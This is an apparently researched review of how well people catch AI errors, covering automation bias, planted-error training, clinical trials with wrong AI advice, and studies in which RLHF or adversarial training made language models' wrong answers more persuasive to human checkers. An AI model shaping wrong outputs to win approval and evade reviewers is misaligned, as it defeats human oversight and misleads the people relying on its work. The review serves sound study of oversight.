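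There is much less evidence that projections keep screeners alert. Buser and colleagues had no comparison group working without projections. They also had no false alarm rates, because the system didn't separate false alarms from bags that screeners had stopped for other reasons, such as too much liquid. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case. Bainbridge opposed a related remedy, artificially increasing how often the computer failed, because workers would stop trusting it. Planted tests don't have to cause this distrust if staff know that someone other than the system's designers planted them.

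Training screeners to recognise weapons has produced clearer but often narrow gains. Schwaninger and Wales reported that screeners performed better after a year of computer-based training that adjusted its difficulty to each person. In a laboratory study described by the University of Illinois News Bureau, 16 young adults got better at spotting knives in X-rayed luggage, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of a different size.

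Teaching people to recognise harmless items, rather than threats, may help. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items, then searched simulated baggage for anything that didn't belong, and their sensitivity improved. The trainer doesn't have to foresee every weapon, so the approach is attractive for Bainbridge's unknown faults. But it depends on harmless bags containing familiar things, and it may not help reviewers catch a wrong refusal letter, which can consist entirely of familiar sentences.

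### Planted errors in manuscripts and code

Reviewing a scientific manuscript is closer to an AI operator's work than searching a suitcase is, because the reviewer has to follow an argument. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported a randomised trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers. One group attended a workshop, another worked through a training package on their own, and a control group had no training.

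On the paper they reviewed before training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. The averages across all groups on the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, meaning that the way a study assigned patients to treatments could favour one treatment, but fewer than 40% of those who didn't recommend rejecting a paper had noticed it.

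Training had a short-lived effect that the group averages don't show. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), an earlier report on the trial by Schroter and colleagues, compared the groups soon after training. The two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors (35% and 33%), against 2.13 (24%) in the control group. About six months later, there was no longer any evidence of a benefit.

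Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. In the two trained groups, 92% and 84% did so, compared with 76% of the control group. They may have become better at finding faults, or just readier to object. The trial couldn't fully separate these effects because every test paper contained planted errors, leaving no sound paper on which to count false alarms.

Code is a more favourable case, because security flaws are often known types of mistake with known remedies. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, as one would expect if the developers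 differed partly in how sure they had to be before reporting one.

This study had no training group, so it provides evidence about experience but not courses or practice with feedback. Years of writing and reading code may teach a developer little about finding security flaws if nobody tells them which ones they missed.

### People who are trying to deceive

Of the studies so far, only the airport's covert tests involved someone actively trying to fool the particular person doing the checking. Research on lie detection deals with deliberate deception. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

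In the terms used for AI review, that is a catch rate of 47% and a false alarm rate of 39%, or a d′ of about 0.2. The claims handler in the earlier example did better, even when the errors were hidden. Police officers and others whose work involves judging honesty were about as inaccurate as everyone else.

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Training improved overall accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, people became better at identifying lies (0.42 standard deviations) but hardly changed on truths (0.06). If training had only made them more suspicious, they would have misjudged more truths, so it seems to have modestly improved their ability to tell lies from truths.

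People improved most when they learned to examine what a speaker said. Training on body language or tone of voice had only small effects, as did training that consisted of feedback on whether each judgement was right. Feedback can't teach people much if the behaviour they are watching contains few reliable signs of lying.

### Why training helped some reviewers more than others

Training seems to help only when errors leave signs that recur from one case to the next and reviewers soon learn whether they judged correctly. The table compares the tasks on both conditions.

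| Task | Recurring signs of an error | Feedback during normal work | Effect of training or experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring automation | For known faults only | Rare | Practice and instructions did not remove complacency or bias; seeing failures led to more checking |
| Searching baggage X-rays | Yes, for familiar weapons | Immediate for projected images | Better detection, sometimes only of items like those in training |
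| Reviewing manuscripts | Some, such as biased randomisation | Slow or absent | Small gain, gone after about six months |
| Reviewing code for security | Often, for known types of flaw | Slow or absent | More experience did not reliably help; no test of training |
| Detecting lies | Few in manner, more in content | Rare | Small to medium gain, mainly in catching lies |

Baggage screening comes closest to meeting both conditions, and its training results are among the best. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies measured different things and none varied both conditions within one task. But the failures fit the same pattern. Lie-detection trainees got feedback but had no reliable signs to look for, and peer reviewers learned about recurring faults but then returned to a job where they seldom found out what they had missed.

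An AI operator can be in either position. If a drafting tool often cites the wrong policy clause, its errors have a recurring sign, and the insurer can build practice cases from letters it has already corrected. The screening and automation results both suggest that such practice would help more than a general warning. The peer-review trial suggests repeating the practice well within six months.

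### What does not carry over to AI review

Practice material for AI operators can go out of date much faster than the library of weapon images used to train X-ray screeners. A model's errors can change with each new version or in response to its reviewers. A gun looks much the same on an X-ray from year to year. Smugglers can hide it better, but they can't change how metal absorbs X-rays.

The lie-detection figures don't transfer directly either. Bond and DePaulo's judges mostly had only the speaker's words and manner to go on, while a claims handler can have the advantage of opening the policy and reading the clause. But an operator who relies on how a letter sounds might do even worse than those judges. Bond and DePaulo found that people who were motivated to be believed tended to look more deceptive. A language model's letter has no facial or vocal cues, and its wrong answers can read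 as smoothly as its right ones.

Planting errors is the most useful practice a deployer can borrow, mainly as a way to measure how many errors operators catch. If an operator reviews 50 letters a day and the insurer plants an error in one of them each day, it would take 100 working days to collect the 100 results that Buser and colleagues needed for a rough comparison between screeners. If the operator caught 80 of those errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. If the planted errors were easier to catch than real ones, as the threat images projected in airport screening seem to be, the measured catch rate would be too high.

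The insurer would also need to be careful with feedback. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projected item. A claims handler could make the same mistake after flagging a suspicious letter and learning that it wasn't a test. Airports use covert tests with real objects as a second check, and Buser and colleagues advise against replacing those tests with projections.

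## Trials in which professionals received wrong AI advice

In several recent trials, doctors and nurses received advice that came from an AI, or that they believed did, and some of it was wrong. In most of these trials, the researchers wrote the errors themselves. No model had shaped the errors to escape notice or argued back when a doctor had doubts. The professionals therefore had an easier job than an operator whose model hides its errors, and that operator is unlikely to do better where they failed.

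### Forty-four physicians with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants were registered physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate their output critically.

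Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wanted, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half got unaltered recommendations.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), describes the scoring. Physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Each part earned points, so a physician who chose the wrong disease could still get credit for sound reasoning. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received the wrong advice.

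Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). When scored only on choosing the most likely diagnosis, the first group averaged 90.5% and the second 76.1%.

A single wrong recommendation probably did more harm than these averages suggest. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group were fine. If those did no harm, the loss on the other three cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest from the New England Journal of Medicine. If the errors affected only those physicians, their loss on those cases was about 40 points. Both figures are rough, since a bad recommendation on one case may have slowed a physician down or reduced their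 confidence on the next.

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that the course did not remove the harm, but not whether it reduced it. Untrained physicians given the same errors might have lost 30 points, the same 14, or even less if the course made its graduates more comfortable relying on ChatGPT.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so the physicians with flawed advice may have done worse than they would have alone, or about the same. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats a finding from a trial that lacks a necessary comparison group as only a "signal" that other researchers should test before anyone relies on it.

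The score isn't a catch rate either, because nobody had to mark a recommendation as right or wrong. A physician might have recognized that a recommendation was wrong and still not known what the patient had.

### Would a wrong colleague do the same damage?

In response to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads reasoning whatever its source. Mistaken referral letters and colleagues also mislead doctors, so on this view the trial did not show that doctors are especially susceptible to wrong advice from AI.

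The design can't rule out this objection, because both groups got their advice from the same model and only its correctness differed. Testing the objection would have required a third group that received the same wrong recommendations under a colleague's name. There is some evidence that the source matters. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which AI advice influenced people's final decisions more than human advice did. But that doesn't establish how much of the 14 points was due to the advice coming from an AI.

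The objection changes little for a hospital that counts on its physicians to catch the AI's errors, because the error gets through either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy. A course on how language models fail addresses the cause if physicians defer to ChatGPT because it is a machine. But if any specific and plausible suggestion can mislead them, knowing how the model works may not help much, and they need some evidence about the case at hand.

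*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial that gives the second explanation a little support. The trial gave 72 physicians trained to use AI access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained errors in three of the six cases for all participants. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers derived the case ratings from three other language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

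So physicians who had already taken a literacy course could still benefit from a hint about which recommendations to doubt. But they received the general figure and the ratings for each case together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The ratings are the more likely cause, because a general figure, like a general warning, doesn't show which recommendations are wrong.

### A heart-sound classifier that got steadily worse

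The share of errors stayed fixed in both of Qazi's trials. Deployers also have to worry about a system that becomes unreliable after months of working well. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice such a change.

The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from what they believed was an AI. The paper calls all of them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were doctors still working under supervision. Before they started, they read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They saw each recording as a graph and could replay it as often as they liked.

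The researchers edited the AI's answers so that its reliability fell in steps, from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to zero in the last. Half of the recordings in every block were abnormal, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the last block, the researchers also paired the sound with a graph from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong.

| Block | AI's accuracy | Healthy hearts called abnormal | Abnormal hearts called normal | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
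|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 | Above the AI's, below their accuracy without it |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 | Above the AI's, below their accuracy without it |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 58.3% |

The last row is the study's closest measure of a catch rate. Every AI answer in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they overruled the AI. They did so 58% of the time. In the first block, they overruled it too often. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 90%, but participants scored 81.5%, which implies that they rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct answers.

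Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked whether anything about the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed the decline. Most participants therefore did not report a decline even when asked, although they had received ten wrong answers in a row, with a graph that didn't match the sound.

Participants' trust in the system fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in their own classifications fell by about the same amount, from 3.39 to 3.04, but earlier. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

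Participants received no feedback on which answers were right, and most operators also work without it. It might have helped, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw the AI's classification of each patient and the outcome of treatment, but they still struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI.

The laboratory task left out information a doctor would normally have, such as the patient's vital signs and appearance. It also compressed into one sitting a decline that might take months on a ward. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice, especially on a busy ward.

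### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A popular remedy for over-reliance on AI is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. This should help because a person who has already examined the evidence can treat the AI's answer as a second opinion rather than a starting point.

Half of Schlicker and colleagues' participants listened to a sound, classified it and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer and deciding whether to change their own. Overall, they did no better than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block they did worse, with 52.1% correct against 64.6%.

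The group's final accuracy fell close to chance because participants gave up correct answers when the AI contradicted them. Their accuracy before seeing the AI's answer did not fall significantly over the four blocks. In the last block, the AI disagreed with participants only when they were right, so no one would have lost accuracy by keeping their first answers. The mismatched graphs are unlikely to explain the drop, since the same graphs were on screen during the first attempt.

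I would be wrong to conclude from this that judging first does harm.

The two groups had 24 members each, and their scores varied widely. In a simple comparison, the gap between them in the last block falls just short of statistical significance, although the difference in pattern across all four blocks was significant. The safer conclusion is that judging first didn't help here.

Physicians' first judgements may be more useful to the hospital than to the physicians themselves. Suppose physicians alone are right about 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would then disagree with a 90% accurate AI on about 30% of recordings, and with an AI that is always wrong on about 75%. A hospital that logged the first judgements and counted disagreements would detect that change within a few dozen recordings, even if no individual physician noticed anything. Schlicker and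 colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions, using tools that track shifts across many patients.

An insurer could do something similar by having the claims handler decide whether the policy covers a burst pipe before opening the draft letter. Each claim would take longer, so the insurer might do this only for a sample of claims.

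Intensive-care doctors who made their own decisions before seeing the advice did much better than the heart-sound participants. Festor and colleagues put 38 of these doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

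If a machine were about to give the AI's dose automatically, the doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% counting requests for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses, which is a lot of false alarms. Their d′ was about 1.5, well above chance.

All 38 doctors made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, so nobody knows whether that order helped. Other differences may explain more. The unsafe doses were extreme, such as a large increase in the blood-pressure drug for a patient whose pressure was already high, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the stopping rate. The doctors were also under no time pressure, and they had been told that the AI had done well on past records but had not yet been evaluated prospectively, which is a weaker recommendation than a claim of 96% accuracy.

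Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors show that they looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones, but didn't go back to the chart or the monitor any more often. They seem to have known from what they had already seen that the dose was wrong. For some of the unsafe doses, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, and succeeded only 5% of the time. However, a nurse following a fixed script is a weaker test of persuasion than a model that can answer the doctor's objection.

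### How much experience helps

The clearest evidence that experience protects people against wrong AI advice comes from a mammography study that Dratsch and colleagues published before 2025. In it, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions from a simulated AI, and 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Sánchez's review gives the results by level of experience.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
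|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists with different levels of experience performed almost equally well when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. A deployer that evaluates its reviewers only when the AI is mostly right might therefore conclude that it doesn't need the more experienced, more expensive ones.

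Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. They might have made some of those mistakes alone, but that is unlikely to explain a fall in accuracy from 82% to 46% unless the images with wrong suggestions were also much harder.

Other studies found less benefit from experience. In Festor and colleagues' simulated ward, doctors with at least five years in intensive care stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and the others stopped 79%, not a significant difference. Taking work experience into account did not change the results of the heart-sound study. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer, examiners wrongly changed 16.4% of decisions after incorrect AI advice, and the rate for experts was not significantly different.

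The samples were small, so the trials could have missed a moderate benefit from experience. Experience may also help more in some tasks than in others. Few of the heart-sound participants were cardiologists, and years of work as an anaesthetist may not teach much about murmurs. The experience that matters is presumably experience with the particular judgement that the AI gets wrong.

The junior doctors in the simulated ward compensated in another way, by asking for a second opinion in 70% of cases, against 28% for their seniors. They stopped or queried 94% of the unsafe doses, compared with 91% for the seniors. A less experienced operator who knows when to ask can be about as safe as an experienced one, if there is somebody to ask. The second opinion may be worth less if the senior doctor also sees the AI's recommendation before giving it.

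In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), researchers describe their series of experiments with nurses. The most worrying finding is that being able to do the task alone is not enough to protect nurses from wrong AI advice. The researchers' method, Joint Activity Testing, measures how people perform with an AI when it does well, moderately and badly, and reports the results separately instead of averaging them.

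In the latest experiment, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Sometimes they worked without AI. At other times they saw the AI's predicted percentage risk of an emergency, its annotations on the patient's vital signs, or both.

Participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases with the AI's best predictions than on their own, and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. On this measure, someone who is 100% worse is equally worried about patients who are in danger and those who are not, and someone who is more than 100% worse is more worried about those who are not. Annotations showing the data behind a prediction had a similar but weaker effect when shown alone. Adding them to the prediction did not significantly change the results, so showing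 people the data, at least in this form, did not protect them from misleading predictions.

The AI's worst predictions concerned cases that the participants handled easily without it, so the nurses and the algorithm should have been able to compensate for each other's weaknesses. Instead, nurses using the AI failed on cases they would have handled well alone. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. The researchers don't attribute the failures to laziness or a conscious decision to defer to the AI. Nearly all the participants were students, so the experiment provides little evidence about highly experienced nurses.

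Clinical training may also change how people respond to AI advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested it and 40.0% of the time when the AI was wrong. This pattern differed between trainees and clinicians who had completed their training. Clinicians' confidence was not related to whether the AI was right.

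Experts also reject good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. An organisation that hires experts to guard against an AI's errors will lose some of the benefit of the AI's correct answers, as happened in the first block of the heart-sound study. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

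Experienced professionals may also lose skill once they rely on AI. According to Sánchez, one study found that doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study compared the periods before and after without a control group, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, it resembles the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in plant operators.

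### Which errors doctors catch

A reviewer can be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching another in the same document. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department that shows this. The trial randomised 153 children to either discharge documents that staff assembled from standard templates or drafts that a language model wrote and doctors then reviewed. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. The errors were the model's own, not planted.

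The doctors removed 18 of the 22 statements (82%) that the model had added without support in the record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations (27%) that it had expanded wrongly. The combined catch rate of 55% is therefore misleading for both kinds of error. Wrong expansions can read naturally in a finished sentence. For example, "BS" in a doctor's notes can mean breath sounds or bowel sounds.

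The difference may have arisen because the doctors had seen the child, so a symptom that nobody had mentioned stood out. They may also have been looking for invented details, since most people who use language models have heard that the models make things up. A wrong expansion adds no new claim, so a doctor has to compare the draft with the original note word by word to catch it.

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a manager who counted edits would have thought the review was working. None of the discrepancies left in the final records for physicians was serious. By contrast, Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that most physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed significant errors, with serious implications for safety.

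Doctors do worse when they have only the text to judge by. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) surveyed 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each read four medical research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half made accurate claims, and half made false claims with plausible explanations.

The physicians said they would act on 31 of the 40 true abstracts and 23 of the 40 false ones. If declining to act counts as flagging, the catch rate was 43% and the false alarm rate 23%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. The sample was so small that these results are barely compatible with physicians having no ability to tell true abstracts from false ones. A doctor might also have a good reason other than suspicion for declining to act on a true abstract, such as wanting to read the full paper first.

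These physicians were experts in the subject and presumably not careless. But an abstract contains none of the data behind it, so they could judge only whether the claim sounded right. The discharge doctors could compare the draft with the patient and the record. Much of the apparent expertise in these trials may depend on having something to check the text against.

### What literacy courses have been shown to do

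There is far less evidence about training courses than about experience. Qazi and colleagues' trial showed that wrong advice still caused a large loss after 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Other studies are more encouraging about courses, but they did not measure whether people resist wrong advice. For example, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from a language model when they also receive AI-literacy training. That could well be because trained doctors make better use of correct advice.

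*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* surveyed nurses at one Romanian hospital. Nurses who knew more about the law on AI were much more likely to follow the correct procedure when using a warning system. Earlier training was more weakly linked to following the procedure, and that link shrank once the researchers accounted for legal knowledge. All the data came from one point in time, so the results may only reflect that conscientious nurses both learn the law and follow the procedure. Following the procedure also doesn't guarantee that a nurse will reject a wrong prediction.

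None of these studies shows that a general AI literacy course raises the share of wrong AI outputs that professionals catch, and general literacy is the only kind of training that the EU's AI Act currently calls for deployers to support. Such courses may still be useful, since the twenty hours of training in Pakistan may have prevented a good deal of harm that nobody could observe.

To find out whether training helps physicians catch AI errors, researchers would need to compare trained and untrained physicians who receive the same wrong advice, along with trained and untrained groups who receive correct advice. The groups with correct advice are needed because a course might raise scores in general, for instance by teaching people to write better prompts, without making anyone better at spotting errors. If the training does help physicians spot errors, wrong advice should lower scores less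 in the trained groups than in the untrained ones.

Such a trial would need about 240 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a course that reduced the loss by seven points, if its measurements were as precise per physician as those of Qazi and colleagues. Groups who practise on the model's known errors would be worth adding, because the people in Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's simulated plant checked their automatic aid more thoroughly once they had seen it fail.

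## Experiments with wrong answers shaped to win approval

The doctors in those trials mostly faced errors that researchers had written. Errors may be harder to catch when they come from a model whose training rewarded it for winning approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by comparing how well people judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. Critics have since found serious faults in the study's training, but not in its human evaluation.

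### Correctness, ratings and the training proxy

A reward is the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. Wen and colleagues distinguish three:

- true correctness, which the developer wants but can seldom afford to measure, because it takes experts with no time limit;
- the human rating, which a person gives in the time available;
- the training proxy, an automatic imitation of human ratings, which developers use because training needs far more scores than people can supply.

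A proxy that imitates human ratings also reproduces their mistakes, so a model trained against it can raise its score without being right more often. The model may or may not also fool human reviewers, because it was trained against the proxy rather than against them.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its benchmark tests, 34 on average. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

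For the reading task, one version of the proxy imitated people's ratings of arguments on that same task, and the other imitated the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. For programming there were too few ratings to imitate, so Wen and colleagues studied how their reviewers worked and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming proxy therefore gave full marks to any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Its scores correlated with the reviewers' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

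Thirty-five readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question and could see the passage on screen. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers as reviewers, had each judge ten practice items, and dismissed those who did badly, such as readers who agreed with whatever the model argued. The practice taught people to use the interface and showed who was careless, but it didn't teach them how to find errors. The study also had no untrained group for comparison.

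### Approval rose but correctness did not

After RLHF, reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, while the share that was correct barely changed. The table shows how the reviewers' judgements changed. Its last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and training proxy | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs approved | Catch rate |
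|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

On the reading task, people were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model trained on ratings from that task. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so three minutes was hardly enough even for the less polished arguments. After the training, the readers did worse than random guessing.

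The reviewers seem to have become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones (a drop in d′), not just more lenient. Leniency alone would have raised approval of both. But if the share of correct outputs stayed constant, the changes in overall approval and error rates imply that approval of correct outputs hardly changed in two of the three settings and fell in the third.

They were trying at least as hard as before. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after. Programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for more than 70% of the readers in both reading settings and for nine of the ten programmers, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. With so few programmers, though, the increase in their error rate was only just statistically significant.

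Readers who approved wrong answers often mentioned evidence that seemed to support those answers, and the model had invented some of it. The model's arguments were also more consistent than before. The wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own simple tests, which some of those programs passed.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness instead of a proxy. Those models were right more often and misled reviewers far less when they were wrong, which suggests that the proxy caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. But a developer might not notice the problem. A detector that uses a model's internal activity had recognised flawed programs from a test model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on flawed programs from the models trained on the proxy.

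### Faults in the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) describes an attempt to build on this work. The reading models the researchers retrained gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of answers, whatever the question. The researchers looked for the cause in the original code.

The code had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, and found that for 86–88% of the examples it was not. The reward model, the network that supplies the proxy score, scored each answer from the question, the two options and the argument, without the story. The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether an answer was right,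 so training could teach the model little besides how to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training in one setting, the reading task with general chatbot preferences. They gave both networks the full story, replaced the Llama 2 model with Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

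Chandna and colleagues had made these changes together, so they ran one more test in which they cut the text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy hardly rose above guessing, but it no longer slipped as the proxy score rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to be right, but it can't fully explain the original decline in accuracy. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the decline entirely to the missing information, which is more than their test supports.

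The programming task had a milder form of the same fault. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because people who rate long texts in practice don't see or read everything either. They also pointed to an earlier study whose human judges couldn't see the full story. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper never mentions limiting the information on purpose. Wen and colleagues' reply is reasonable for the reward model, since hurried raters do judge text without its source. It is less convincing for the cuts to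 what the model itself could read, which have nothing to do with how people rate.

### Two claims to keep apart

The dispute mainly casts doubt on one of the experiment's two claims, that ordinary RLHF, run by people who intend no deception, makes wrong answers more persuasive. Few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it has no means of answering. Chandna and colleagues don't reject the general idea, and they note that models trained on user feedback have already learned to mislead people in commercial products. But they doubt that this experiment reveals much about how often this happens.

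A developer could still make a similar mistake without noticing. For example, the firm that supplies the insurer's drafting tool might train it on ratings from people who see each letter but not the policy. Those raters can reward a citation for sounding confident, but they can't check whether it is correct.

The other claim is that people approved these particular wrong answers more often. How a model came to write an answer makes no difference to a reader who has three minutes to judge it. This claim is therefore the more important one for an operator, who receives the finished answer and knows little about the training behind it. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so their critique neither confirms nor undermines this result. The exact rates may not carry over to current models, because a model given the whole policy will probably make fewer and different errors than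 one that had to guess.

Researchers at OpenAI saw a similar effect when they produced persuasive errors on purpose. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write wrong solutions to school maths problems that a smaller checking model would accept. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and their accuracy on the wrong ones fell as the training went on. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study was a pilot with design flaws. In a separate test, they trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions also became harder for the contractors to judge, because they grew long and eventually almost unintelligible.

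### Wrong answers from fluent assistants

Other experiments used models that were wrong because the questions were hard or because researchers told them to mislead. Most participants were untrained members of the public.

Merely seeing a wrong answer can do harm. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

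In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with AI. So the model led some people to give up answers they would have got right, in addition to filling gaps in their knowledge. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose with AI from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

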